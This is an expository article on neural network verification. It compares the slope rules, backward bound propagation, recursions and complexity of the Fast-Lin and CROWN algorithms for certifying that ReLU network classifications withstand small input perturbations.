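# Fast-Lin and CROWN: shared and adaptive slopes in certified robustness bounds for ReLU networks

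## What a certified lower bound on adversarial distortion is

Fast-Lin and CROWN are two algorithms from 2018 that compute a distance around an input within which a neural network's classification provably stays the same. They belong to neural network verification, which proves properties of trained networks by calculation, whereas ordinary testing only samples their behaviour. The property they verify is robustness, which means that a small change to the input should not change the output class. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls robustness the most-studied correctness property of neural networks, partly because it is so generic. It is easy to require that two nearly identical photographs get the same label, even though nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat. Networks often violate that requirement. An input altered slightly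 so that its class changes is called an adversarial example, and light vandalism to a stop sign can be enough to produce one.

A ReLU network passes an input vector x, such as the pixel values of an image, through m layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a fixed weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b. Every layer but the last then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), σ(y) = max(y, 0), to each coordinate. The input y to a neuron's ReLU is called its pre-activation. The last layer produces one score per class, f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. CROWN also handles other activation functions, such as tanh and the sigmoid, but Fast-Lin handles only ReLU, so a comparison of the two concerns ReLU networks.

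### Bounds from above and from below

Whether a change is small depends on how distance is measured. The ℓp ball of radius ε around an input x0 is the set of all x with ‖x − x0‖p ≤ ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, distance is the largest change to any one coordinate, so every pixel may change by up to ε at once. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean distance, and the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes. Changing 100 pixels by 0.01 each has size 0.01 in ℓ∞, 0.1 in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ1, so radii in different norms are not comparable.

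The minimum adversarial distortion r0 is the size, in the chosen norm, of the smallest change to the input x0 that changes the network's prediction. The margin of the predicted class c over another class j is the difference between their scores, g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x). The prediction stays c as long as the margin over every other class is positive.

An attack is a search for an adversarial example. If it finds one at distance 0.08, then r0 is at most 0.08, so a successful attack gives an upper bound. An unsuccessful attack gives no bound, because an adversarial example may lie where the search did not look. A certificate is a proof that no input within distance r changes the answer, so r, called the certified radius, is a lower bound on r0. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which introduced Fast-Lin, compares these bounds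 with the exact distortion on a toy digit classifier small enough to solve exactly. On average, Fast-Lin certified an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, the exact distortion was 0.078, and the best attack succeeded at 0.081.

Zero is always a valid certified radius, but a useless one. Multiplying together the norms of the weight matrices gives a valid radius above zero, but on deep networks it is usually too small to help much. Sampling methods can produce estimates much closer to r0, but without a guarantee, so an estimate may exceed r0 without anyone knowing. A certified radius can never exceed r0, so a larger one is better. If CROWN certifies a larger radius than Fast-Lin on the same network, its bound is tighter, but the network is no more robust, because r0 does not depend on the method.

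### Pre-activation intervals and unstable neurons

As x ranges over the ball, each neuron's pre-activation ranges over some set of values. A pre-activation interval is a pair of proved limits, l and u, with l ≤ y ≤ u for every x in the ball. In the first layer these limits are exact. A neuron with weight vector w and bias b has pre-activation w·x + b, whose extremes over the ball are

w·x0 + b ± ε‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

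For an ℓ∞ ball, q is 1 and ‖w‖q is the sum of the absolute weights. A neuron with weights 2 and −1 and no bias has a pre-activation of 0.6 at the input (0.5, 0.4). At ε = 0.1 the interval is 0.6 ± 0.3, or [0.3, 0.9], and at ε = 0.3 it is 0.6 ± 0.9, or [−0.3, 1.5].

The signs of l and u sort neurons into three kinds:

- If l is at least 0, the neuron is always on and its output equals its pre-activation.
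- If u is at most 0, the neuron is always off and its output is 0.
- If l is below 0 and u above it, the neuron is unstable: it may be on for some inputs in the ball and off for others.

The neuron in the example is always on at ε = 0.1, becomes unstable just above ε = 0.2, and remains unstable at ε = 0.3.

Only unstable neurons need to be approximated. If a neuron is always on or always off over its interval, the ReLU is a straight line there, and that line can replace it with no error. If every neuron were like this, the margin would be a single linear function of x (plus a constant) across the whole ball, and the same formula as above would give its minimum. An unstable neuron has the ReLU's bend inside its interval. With k unstable neurons, there can be up to 2^k combinations of on and off, each with its own linear function, so 30 unstable neurons can give more than a billion. Fast-Lin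 and CROWN avoid enumerating these combinations by replacing each unstable neuron's ReLU with two straight lines, one above it and one below, which introduces some error.

Beyond the first layer, that error also affects the limits l and u, because they are computed from the lines used to bound earlier neurons. The computed interval can be wider than the true range, so a neuron that is always on may be treated as unstable and approximated unnecessarily.

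### From a yes-or-no test to a radius

For a chosen ε, both methods compute a number below which the margin cannot fall anywhere in the ball. If that number is positive, ε is a certified radius. One would like to solve directly for the largest such ε, but Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, the paper that introduced CROWN, explain why no convenient formula exists. The bound contains ε openly, in a term like ε‖w‖q, and also hides it in the lines themselves, because the lines depend on l and u and these move as ε grows. Both methods therefore use binary search:

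1. Pick a rival class j and replace the last layer's weights with the difference between the row for c and the row for j, treating the biases likewise. The network's single output is now the margin.
2. Pick a starting ε and compute pre-activation intervals layer by layer. The lower limit at the last layer is the lower bound on the margin.
3. If it is positive, try a larger ε; otherwise try a smaller one.
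4. Stop when the largest radius that passed and the smallest that failed are close enough, and report the one that passed.

Suppose the test passes at 0.02, fails at 0.04 and passes at 0.03. The search has then narrowed to the interval between 0.03 and 0.04, and ten more halvings shrink that interval to a width of about 0.00001. Running the search against each rival class and taking the smallest result gives a radius within which no perturbation can change the predicted class.

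The first step bounds the difference f_c − f_j directly, which gives a tighter result than bounding f_c from below and f_j from above separately. Separate bounds would also be valid, but they would let the two scores take their worst values at different inputs, whereas a real adversarial example is a single input.

If the test fails at some radius, the method has not proved robustness there, but there may still be no adversarial example. A pass proves robustness at that radius regardless of the results at other radii, so the search cannot return a false certificate.

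Current tools are built around the same test. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier descended from CROWN whose basic task is to show that a function F(x) is positive for every x in a region. The usual pipeline starts with an attack. If that finds no counterexample, the verifier computes one round of linear bounds, and if those are inconclusive, it splits the region into smaller pieces and bounds each piece again. Smaller regions have narrower intervals and fewer unstable neurons, so the bounds tighten, but the number of pieces can grow very large.

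### Why exact answers are costly

In the worst case, computing r0 exactly means working through every on-off combination. Verifying robustness for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. In 2018, Reluplex, an exact solver published the year before, could take several hours for one input to a network with 300 hidden neurons.

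Some NP-complete problems have fast algorithms that come within a guaranteed factor of the right answer, so Weng and colleagues asked whether robustness is one of them. A method has approximation ratio α if the true distortion r0 is never more than α times its certified radius r. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n for the ℓ1 version of the problem, where n is the number of neurons and o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. When n is 10,000, ln n is about 9.2.

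The proof turns a known hard problem, set cover, into a network. Set cover gives n elements and d sets of them, and asks for the fewest sets that together contain every element. The paper's warm-up version, with inputs restricted to 0 and 1, shows the idea. The network has one input per set, and setting that input to 1 means choosing the set. For each element i there is a hidden unit

v_i = 1 − max(0, 1 − s_i),

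where s_i is the number of chosen sets that contain i. It equals 1 if some chosen set contains the element and 0 if none does. The output is max(0, v_1 + … + v_n − n + 1), which is positive only if every element is covered. Start from the input with all zeros. The output turns positive exactly when the chosen sets form a cover, and the ℓ1 distance travelled is the number of sets chosen. So r0 is the size of the smallest cover, and a good approximation to one is a good approximation to the other. Earlier work had already ruled out a (1 − o(1)) ln n approximation to set cover unless P = NP.

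With real-valued inputs there is a loophole, since an adversary could choose many sets by a fraction each. Weng and colleagues closed it with an extra unit for each set that stays at or below zero until its input exceeds 1 − 1/d. An adversarial input must then push a whole cover's worth of coordinates above that level, and r0 matches the size of the smallest cover to within a factor of 1 − 1/d. (The n here is the number of elements. The construction also spends neurons on the sets and on taking maxima and minima, so the constant in front of the logarithm depends on how one counts neurons; the logarithmic growth does not.)

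The theorem is a worst-case result for the ℓ1 norm, so it does not show that any particular trained network is hard to certify. It implies that Fast-Lin and CROWN, which both run in polynomial time, cannot guarantee bounds of that quality for every network unless P = NP. Their radii are always valid, but one has to measure how far they fall short of r0.

The condition "unless P = NP" remains unresolved. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in December, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), that the problem is still open and a proof looks far off. The Fast-Lin paper also has a corollary that no algorithm running in time 2^{o(n^c)}, for some fixed c between 0 and 1, achieves the same ratio. This ruled out many algorithms slower than polynomial, but it assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that every algorithm for the logic problem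 3-SAT needs time at least 2^{δn} on n variables, for some fixed δ above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false, which undermines the corollary. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the proof gives an algorithm whose exponent grows like n log log n/√(log n), which is eventually smaller than δn for every δ above zero.

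The corollary is therefore no longer supported, but the theorem still holds because it never used the hypothesis. The corollary could still be true, as Fortnow notes of all the results that rested on the hypothesis. It may even be repairable. Because it leaves the constant c free, a weaker assumption, that 3-SAT needs time 2^{n^a} for some fixed a above zero, ought to yield a statement of the same form, and the new algorithm does not come close to refuting that assumption. The algorithm also does not make exact verification fast. It gives nothing new for several other NP-complete problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables, and in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of it will ever beat the clause-learning method that SAT solvers already use in practice.

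### The two methods

Eight researchers at MIT, UC Davis, Harvard and UT Austin presented Fast-Lin at the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning in Stockholm. Five researchers at UCLA, MIT and IBM Research followed with CROWN in November of that year. Huan Zhang and Tsui-Wei Weng shared first authorship of both papers, and the second treats Fast-Lin as a special case of CROWN. For ReLU networks, the two methods draw the same line above each unstable neuron but differ in the line below it. Fast-Lin gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, while CROWN chooses the lower slope separately for each neuron. The question in comparing them is when CROWN's choice of slope gives a larger certified radius, and how much larger.

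## The two slope rules at a single neuron

For an unstable neuron with pre-activation y in [l, u], the ReLU outputs 0 when y is negative and y otherwise, so its graph bends at 0. Fast-Lin and CROWN both enclose this graph between an upper and a lower line on the interval.

### One line above, many below

A valid upper line must be at least 0 at y = l and at least u at y = u. The lowest line that meets both conditions is the chord, which passes through the points (l, 0) and (u, u):

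u(y − l)/(u − l), with slope u/(u − l).

The chord stays above the ReLU between those points too. For negative y, the ReLU is 0 and the chord is not negative because y is at least l. For positive y, we need y(u − l) ≤ u(y − l). Cancelling uy on both sides leaves −ly ≤ −lu, and dividing by −l, which is positive, gives y ≤ u. No other valid upper line is tighter at any point, because it must be at least as high as the chord at both ends and therefore everywhere in between. Zhang and colleagues' general recipe for CROWN also permits steeper lines through (l, 0), but these only loosen the bound. Both methods use the chord for ReLU.

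No single line below the graph is best. Every line ay with a between 0 and 1 is valid, because it is at most 0 for negative y and at most y for positive y. If a were negative, the line would be above 0 for negative y, and if a were greater than 1, it would be above y for positive y. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) gives this argument for DeepPoly, a verification method very close to CROWN.

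The family ay contains every lower line worth considering. If a valid line has a slope between 0 and 1 but misses the origin, raising it until it touches the origin makes it tighter everywhere. A valid line with slope above 1 never rises above the line y on the interval, and one with negative slope never rises above 0. Every line in the family passes through the origin, so increasing a moves the line closer to the ReLU for positive y and further from it for negative y.

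One could avoid choosing a slope by keeping both extreme lower lines, 0 and y. Together with the chord, they enclose the triangle relaxation, the smallest convex region that contains the graph. But the DeepPoly paper points out that an expression in which p neurons have positive coefficients would then have 2^p possible lower bounds, more than a million for p = 20. Keeping one lower line per neuron gives a single bound but requires choosing the slope a.

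The two rules are:

- **Tied slopes (Fast-Lin):** a = u/(u − l), the slope of the chord.
- **Area rule (CROWN):** a = 1 if u ≥ |l|, and a = 0 otherwise.

Current tools still use the same family of lines. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes a verifier that fixes the chord and allows the slope a to take any value from 0 to 1. Its standard CROWN mode sets this slope by a fixed rule, and its α-CROWN mode starts from that value and searches for a better one.

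### What each rule minimises

The vertical gap between the ReLU and the line ay is a|y| to the left of the origin and (1 − a)y to the right. On each side the gap grows from 0 at the origin to its largest value at the end of the interval, so the space between the two graphs consists of two triangles. The left one has height a|l| and width |l|, and the right one has height (1 − a)u and width u. The total area is

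[a·l² + (1 − a)·u²]/2.

This area is linear in a, so an endpoint gives the minimum. If u is larger than |l|, the area falls as a rises, so the best choice is a = 1. If u is smaller, the best choice is a = 0. The area rule therefore attains the minimum, min(l², u²)/2.

For tied slopes, a = u/(u + |l|) and 1 − a = |l|/(u + |l|). Substituting these into the formula gives u|l|(|l| + u)/[2(u + |l|)] = u|l|/2. The area rule's result is min(u, |l|)/max(u, |l|) times this, so the two areas are equal when u = |l| and the area rule's is smaller otherwise.

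The tied slope is better if the rules are compared instead by their largest gap, which is the greater of a|l| at the left end and (1 − a)u at the right end. Raising a increases the left gap and decreases the right one, so the greater of the two is smallest when they are equal. Solving a|l| = (1 − a)u gives a = u/(u + |l|), which is the tied slope, and the largest gap is then u|l|/(u + |l|). Under the area rule, the largest gap is min(u, |l|), which is always bigger.

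| Interval [l, u] | Rule | Lower slope a | Area below the ReLU | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 3] | Tied slopes | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75, at both ends |
| [−1, 3] | Area rule | 1 | 0.5 | 1, at y = −1 |
| [−3, 1] | Tied slopes | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.75, at both ends |
| [−3, 1] | Area rule | 0 | 0.5 | 1, at y = 1 |
| [−1, 1] | Tied slopes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5, at both ends |
| [−1, 1] | Area rule | 1 | 0.5 | 1, at y = −1 |

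Tied slopes minimise the largest gap over the interval, and the area rule minimises the gap's total area. The trade-off depends on how lopsided the interval is. Switching from tied slopes to the area rule multiplies the area by ρ and the largest gap by 1 + ρ, where ρ = min(u, |l|)/max(u, |l|). On [−1, 3], where ρ is 1/3, the area falls by two thirds and the largest gap grows by a third. On [−1, 1], where ρ is 1, the area stays the same and the largest gap doubles.

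These areas count only the space under the ReLU. The space between the ReLU and the chord is u|l|/2 under either rule, so the full region between the two lines shrinks by a smaller fraction. On [−1, 3] its area falls from 3 to 2, and the reduction is always less than half.

The line with the smaller area can still be looser at some points. On [−1, 3], the area rule's line is exact at y = 3, where the tied line reaches only 2.25. At y = −1, where the ReLU is 0, the tied line is closer, at −0.75 compared with −1 for the area rule's line. Which line gives the better bound on the margin depends on the value of y at the worst input in the ball, and neither rule uses that value.

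### Other arguments for the same slopes

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, used the same pair of lines in a verifier called Neurify. They proved that no lower line, whether or not it passes through the origin, has a smaller worst error than the one with the tied slope. A line with a smaller worst error would have gaps below u|l|/(u + |l|) at both l and u. It would then pass above 0 at y = 0, where the ReLU is 0, so it would not be a lower bound. The chord's largest gap, at y = 0, is also u|l|/(u + |l|), and a similar argument shows that no upper line can have a smaller one.

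Brix and Noll (2020), whose verifier *Debona* is built on Neurify, objected that minimising the larger of the two end errors rules out accepting a slightly larger error at one end in exchange for a much smaller one at the other. They instead minimised the sum of the end errors, a|l| + (1 − a)u. This sum is also linear in a, and its minimum is at a = 1 if l + u ≥ 0 and at a = 0 otherwise, which is the area rule again. Minimising the area gives more weight to the error on the longer side than minimising the sum does, but both always lead to the same endpoint.

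The tied slope minimises the area between the two lines if they have to be parallel. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) considers every valid pair of parallel lines around an unstable ReLU, the kind of enclosure that keeps the computed set a zonotope. If the common slope λ is below the chord's slope, the area between the lines is (1 − λ)u(u − l), which shrinks as λ rises. Above the chord's slope, the area is λ|l|(u − l), which grows with λ. The minimum is therefore at the chord's slope, λ = u/(u − l), where the area is u|l|. On [−1, 3], tied slopes enclose an area of 3, while giving both lines a slope of 1 would enclose an area of 4. The area rule achieves an area of 2 on this interval only because its lower line need not be parallel to the chord.

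### Why each paper chose its rule

Weng and colleagues write that their choice of tied slopes "is due to computation efficiency"; they do not justify it by either kind of error. Suppose a neuron feeds the output with weight w, and let d be the chord's slope. A lower bound on the output uses the neuron's lower line if w is positive and its upper line if w is negative, and an upper bound uses the reverse. Because the lines are parallel, the term in y is w·d·y in all four cases, and only the upper line adds a constant, −w·d·l. The two output bounds therefore share one linear function and differ only in their constants.

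Neurify uses the same slope for both bounds, so it can pass one function per neuron forward through the layers, and the number of steps is proportional to the number of layers. When the slopes differ, this no longer works. Brix and Noll had to trace the paths back from each neuron to the input, and the number of steps grew with the square of the number of layers.

Zhang and colleagues justify CROWN's slope rule by its accuracy. The rule always minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU, and they expect a closer line to yield a larger certified radius. That expectation is a heuristic, since the derivation above proves only that the area is minimal at each neuron and does not cover the margin at the end of the network.

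### The jump at u = |l|

The tied slope varies smoothly with l and u, whereas the area rule's slope jumps at u = |l|. With l fixed at −1, raising u from 0.99 to 1 moves the tied slope from 0.497 to 0.5. The area rule's slope goes from 0 to 1, and its lower line at y = −1 drops from 0 to −1. The area hardly changes, from 0.49 to 0.5, because at u = |l| every slope between 0 and 1 leaves the same area. The choice of slope there is therefore a convention. CROWN takes a = 1 in a tie, and DeepPoly, which otherwise follows the same rule, takes a = 0. This tie occurs in the DeepPoly paper's worked example, where two neurons both have the interval [−2, 2].

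In the first layer, enlarging the ball cannot trigger the jump, because the interval is centred on the neuron's pre-activation at the unperturbed input x0. Hence u ≥ |l| exactly when that pre-activation is at least 0, whatever the value of ε. The area rule therefore uses the line y if the neuron is on at x0, and the line 0 if it is off. The neuron with weights 2 and −1 from the earlier example has a pre-activation of 0.6 at x0, so its slope under the area rule is 1 at every radius that makes it unstable. Its tied slope falls from 0.83 at ε = 0.3, where the interval is [−0.3, 1.5], to 0.6 at ε = 1, where the interval is [−2.4, 3.6]. The area rule's advantage also shrinks, since it leaves a fifth of the tied area at ε = 0.3 and two thirds at ε = 1.

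In deeper layers, the neuron's value at x0 need not be the midpoint of the computed interval, so changing ε can flip the slope. Changing the weights can flip the slope in any layer, which matters when the bound is part of a training objective.

### Lines for sigmoid and tanh

The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−y)), and tanh are S-shaped: they curve upwards for negative y and downwards for positive y. Neither has a straight piece, so every neuron needs approximating unless its interval is a single point. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three cases for CROWN:

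- If l is at least 0, the curve bends downwards throughout. The lower line joins its two endpoints, and the upper line is a tangent at any point of the interval.
- If u is at most 0, the roles swap. The upper line joins the endpoints, and the lower line is a tangent.
- If the interval contains 0 in its interior, the upper line starts at the left endpoint and touches the curve at some point d ≥ 0. The lower line ends at the right endpoint and touches the curve at some point d ≤ 0. There is no closed formula for d, so a binary search finds it. If d falls beyond the far end of the interval, the line through both endpoints takes the tangent's place.

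The two slopes usually differ. For tanh on [−1, 3], the upper line has a slope of about 0.82 and the lower line has a slope of about 0.44. On [−1, 1], the curve's symmetry makes both slopes 0.82, so the lines are parallel, about 0.11 apart.

Parallel lines are possible on every interval. Singh and colleagues (2018) give both lines the smaller of the curve's two end slopes, min(σ′(l), σ′(u)), with one line through each endpoint of the curve. This pair has the smallest area among parallel pairs that stay within the output range from σ(l) to σ(u). Staying within that range can loosen the bounds. For tanh on [−1, 1], the slope is 0.42 and the lines are 0.68 apart, but the upper line reaches only tanh(1), about 0.76, whereas CROWN's reaches 0.87. DeepPoly uses the same parallel pair for any S-shaped curve whose interval crosses 0, even though its two lines for an unstable ReLU are never parallel.

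Later work has made the slopes adjustable for these curves too. Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024) derived upper and lower lines that rotate around the sigmoid as an optimiser tunes them, a method they call α-sig. However, the verifier that LeCates and Wu describe optimises slopes for ReLU and supports only fixed lines for the sigmoid.

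## How the lines are carried through a whole network

The two lines at an unstable neuron bound only that neuron's output. To bound the margin, Fast-Lin and CROWN substitute the lines into the network's formula, starting at the output and moving back one layer at a time until the only variable left is the input x. This procedure, called backward bound propagation, is the same in both methods except for the slopes.

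Layer k has weights W(k), biases b(k), pre-activations y(k) and outputs h(k). Then h(0) = x, y(k) = W(k)h(k−1) + b(k), and h(k) = σ(y(k)) for every layer but the last. The last layer, m, has a single row of weights, equal to the predicted class's row minus a rival's, so its output is the margin.

### One layer back from the margin

Suppose the last hidden layer has two neurons, both with the pre-activation interval [−1, 3], and

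margin = 2σ(y₁) − σ(y₂) + 1.

As before, the sign of the coefficient determines which line to use. A lower bound on the margin uses the lower line for σ(y₁) and the upper line for σ(y₂), because −σ(y₂) is smallest when σ(y₂) is largest. An upper bound uses the opposite lines.

On [−1, 3] the upper line is 0.75(y + 1). The lower line is 0.75y with tied slopes and y under the area rule. Substituting them gives:

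| Rule | Lower bound on the margin | Upper bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Tied slopes | 1.5y₁ − 0.75y₂ + 0.25 | 1.5y₁ − 0.75y₂ + 2.5 |
| Area rule | 2y₁ − 0.75y₂ + 0.25 | 1.5y₁ − y₂ + 2.5 |

The pre-activations y₁ and y₂ are themselves weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. Substituting those sums and collecting terms gives a new weighted sum plus a constant, which has the same form as the margin had at the start. Zhang and colleagues call the new coefficients equivalent weights, because the bound now looks like the output of a network with one layer fewer. The same two substitutions therefore work again. For a lower bound, the full procedure is:

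1. Let v be the last layer's row of weights and t its bias.
2. Pass through the ReLUs of the layer below. Multiply each coefficient v_i by the slope of neuron i's lower line if v_i is positive, and by the slope of its upper line if v_i is negative. If the neuron is unstable and v_i was negative, also add the upper line's constant, −v_i·d_i·l_i, to t, where d_i is the chord's slope.
3. Pass through that layer's weights. Add v·b(k) to t, then replace v with vW(k).
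4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each earlier layer, until v multiplies x.

When a neuron is always on, both lines have slope 1 and its coefficient stays the same, but when it is always off, both slopes are 0 and its coefficient becomes 0.

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026), a paper on proving a network's robustness without disclosing its weights, describes the procedure as alternating between a bound on the target that is linear in a layer's outputs and one that is linear in the same layer's pre-activations. Step 2 turns the first bound into the second and is the only step that loses tightness, since step 3 is exact. Each pass through a layer of ReLUs can lower the bound but never raise it above the true margin, so the final linear function lies at or below the margin everywhere in the ball.

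Li and colleagues compare this with backpropagation, the standard method for computing a network's gradient, which also moves from output to input and multiplies by a local factor at each neuron. If no neuron is unstable, all the slopes are 0 or 1, and the final coefficients equal the gradient of the margin with respect to the input.

### Minimising over the ball

What remains is a linear function v·x + t. The formula for a first-layer neuron's lower limit also gives this function's minimum over the ball:

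v·x0 + t − ε‖v‖q.

Here ‖v‖q is the dual norm of v, the largest value of v·z over all z with ‖z‖p at most 1. Computing the bound requires no solver, and the worst input has an explicit form. Under ℓ∞, every coordinate moves by ε against the sign of its coefficient. Under ℓ2, the input moves a distance ε in the direction −v. Under ℓ1, only the coordinate with the largest coefficient in absolute value moves, again by ε against the sign of its coefficient.

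Unrolling the constant t shows where the bound loses ground. Let A(k) be the coefficients on the pre-activations of layer k, that is, v just after step 2, and let A(0) be the final coefficients on x. For either method the lower bound is

A(0)x0 + b(m) + Σ A(k)b(k) − ε‖A(0)‖q − Σ |A_i(k)|·|l_i(k)|,

where the first sum runs over the hidden layers and the last runs over every unstable neuron with a negative coefficient. The term with ε allows for movement within the ball, and the last sum is the price of the upper lines. Lower lines pass through the origin, so they add no constant. A poor lower line does its damage only through the coefficients.

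### The two recursions

Weng and colleagues write Fast-Lin with matrices, so that one calculation covers every output at once. Row j of each matrix A(k) holds the coefficients for output j. For each hidden layer, D(k) is a diagonal matrix with one slope per neuron: u/(u − l) if the neuron is unstable, 1 if it is always on and 0 if it is always off. D(0) is the identity matrix. The recursion is

A(m−1) = W(m)D(m−1), A(k−1) = A(k)W(k)D(k−1).

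Signs matter only for the constants. Two more matrices, T(k) and H(k), record the lower limit l of each unstable neuron whose upper line enters the bound. T(k) contains l where the coefficient in A(k) is positive, for use in upper bounds. H(k) contains l where the coefficient is negative, for use in lower bounds. All their other entries are 0. With A_j for row j of A, and H_j and T_j for column j of H and T, the closed-form bounds on output j are

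lower: A_j(0)x0 − ε‖A_j(0)‖q + b_j(m) + Σ A_j(k)(b(k) − H_j(k)),

upper: A_j(0)x0 + ε‖A_j(0)‖q + b_j(m) + Σ A_j(k)(b(k) − T_j(k)),

with both sums running from k = 1 to m − 1.

CROWN needs one recursion for upper bounds, with coefficient matrices Λ(k), and another for lower bounds, with matrices Ω(k). Both start from the identity matrix at k = m:

Λ(k−1) = (Λ(k)W(k)) ⊙ λ(k−1), Ω(k−1) = (Ω(k)W(k)) ⊙ ω(k−1).

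The symbol ⊙ means entrywise multiplication. The matrices λ and ω contain slopes, each chosen by the sign of the entry it multiplies. In λ, a neuron gets the slope of its upper line if the entry of Λ(k)W(k) is at least 0, and the slope of its lower line otherwise. In ω, the choice is reversed. The input has no ReLU, so every entry of λ(0) and ω(0) is 1.

Zhang and colleagues write each line as slope × (y + offset). For an unstable ReLU the upper line has slope u/(u − l) and offset −l, and the lower line has slope a and offset 0. The matrices Δ(k) and Θ(k) collect the offsets that go with the chosen slopes, and are 0 at k = m. With subscript j used as before, the closed forms are

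lower: Ω_j(0)x0 − ε‖Ω_j(0)‖q + Σ Ω_j(k)(b(k) + Θ_j(k)),

upper: Λ_j(0)x0 + ε‖Λ_j(0)‖q + Σ Λ_j(k)(b(k) + Δ_j(k)),

with sums from k = 1 to m.

The symbols correspond as follows:

| Quantity at layer k | Fast-Lin | CROWN, lower bound | CROWN, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients on pre-activations | A(k) | Ω(k) | Λ(k) |
| Slopes | D(k) | ω(k) | λ(k) |
| Offsets | −H(k) for lower bounds, −T(k) for upper bounds | Θ(k) | Δ(k) |

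A diagonal matrix is enough for Fast-Lin because each neuron has the same slope for every output being bounded. In CROWN, the same neuron may need its lower slope for one output and its upper slope for another, so λ and ω have an entry for each output-neuron pair. CROWN must also check a coefficient's sign before multiplying it by the slope, because a lower slope of 0 makes the coefficient 0.

The recursions in both papers assume that the layers form a chain. Many networks also have skip connections, which feed a layer's output to more than one later point. The verifier that LeCates and Wu describe handles these by adding up the coefficients from all those later points before it processes the layer. The derivation above assumes exact arithmetic, but their verifier, like other leading ones, computes its bounds in floating-point arithmetic, so its guarantee holds only up to rounding error.

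### What tied slopes save

Setting a = u/(u − l) in CROWN makes λ and ω equal, so Λ(k) and Ω(k) are equal at every layer, including the input, and both are Fast-Lin's A(k). Because the upper and lower lines are parallel, both bounds can use the same coefficient matrix at each layer. Weng and colleagues identify this as the key to their method's speed.

In the two-neuron example, tied slopes give both bounds the coefficients 1.5 and −0.75, so they are 2.25 apart everywhere. Under the area rule, the lower bound has coefficients 2 and −0.75 and the upper bound has 1.5 and −1, so the distance between them varies. The bounds meet at y₁ = y₂ = 3 and are 3 apart at y₁ = y₂ = −1.

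With tied slopes, subtracting one closed form from the other gives the width of the interval that Fast-Lin computes for an output:

2ε‖A_j(0)‖q + Σ |A_ji(k)|·|l_i(k)|,

where the sum now runs over all unstable neurons. If the coefficient is positive, the neuron's constant raises the upper bound. If it is negative, the constant lowers the lower bound by the same formula. Every unstable neuron therefore widens the interval in proportion to the size of its coefficient, whatever the sign.

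### Intervals for the hidden layers

The lines at a neuron depend on its l and u, so the final pass cannot begin until every hidden neuron has an interval. A neuron in layer k is the output of a smaller network that stops at layer k, and the same procedure can bound it. The order is forced:

1. Compute the first layer's intervals exactly from the dual norm.
2. Use them to fix the lines in layer 1, and run a backward pass from layer 2 to the input to get layer 2's intervals.
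3. Fix the lines in layer 2, run a pass from layer 3 to the input, and continue in this way up to the margin.

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as dynamic programming, with each layer's bound built from the previous layer's. Its formulation needs only a routine for lower bounds, which gives l when applied to a neuron's pre-activation and −u when applied to the negated pre-activation. Negating the pre-activation flips every coefficient's sign, which is why upper bounds use the lower line where the coefficient is negative.

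Interval arithmetic takes less computation than a backward pass. It computes each layer's limits from the previous layer's limits alone, so it loses the connection between neurons that depend on the same input. For example, if two neurons both output x, with x between 1 and 2, interval arithmetic places their difference between −1 and 1, while a backward pass subtracts one x from the other and gets exactly 0. In a worked example in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025), interval arithmetic gives an output range of [−56, 32], while the true range is [−33, 18.89].

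LeCates and Wu combine interval arithmetic with backward propagation. Their verifier first runs interval arithmetic through the whole network, then skips the backward pass for any layer where the intervals show that every neuron is always on or always off. A faster mode uses backward propagation only for the output, but gives looser bounds.

Even with backward passes, each neuron's lines have to hold over its whole interval, regardless of which pre-activations can occur together. Chiu and colleagues point out that this loosens the bounds especially under the ℓ2 norm. The smallest box around an n-dimensional ball has corners √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 28 times as far in 784 dimensions. Both Fast-Lin and CROWN are affected, because they build their lines from separate intervals.

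### Computational cost

Suppose every layer has n neurons and the network has n outputs. Multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications, while scaling the columns by slopes takes only n². A backward pass from layer k to the input multiplies by k − 1 weight matrices, so it takes about (k − 1)n³ multiplications. The passes for k from 1 to m require m(m − 1)/2 matrix products, or O(m²n³) multiplications in total. The computation therefore grows about eightfold when the network's width doubles and about fourfold when its depth doubles.

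CROWN makes two passes per layer, one for each bound, so it needs m(m − 1) products. Fast-Lin needs half as many, which fits the roughly twofold difference in running time that Zhang and colleagues measured.

To bound a new layer, Fast-Lin can also reuse the matrices saved from the previous layer, multiplying them by one new factor, W(k)D(k−1), because the slopes in D do not depend on which neuron is the target. CROWN cannot do this, since the new layer's weights may change the signs that select the slopes further back. Fast-Lin's computation still grows faster than linearly with depth, because the constants in T and H depend on the sign of the accumulated coefficient at every earlier layer, so it has to update all the saved matrices for each new layer.

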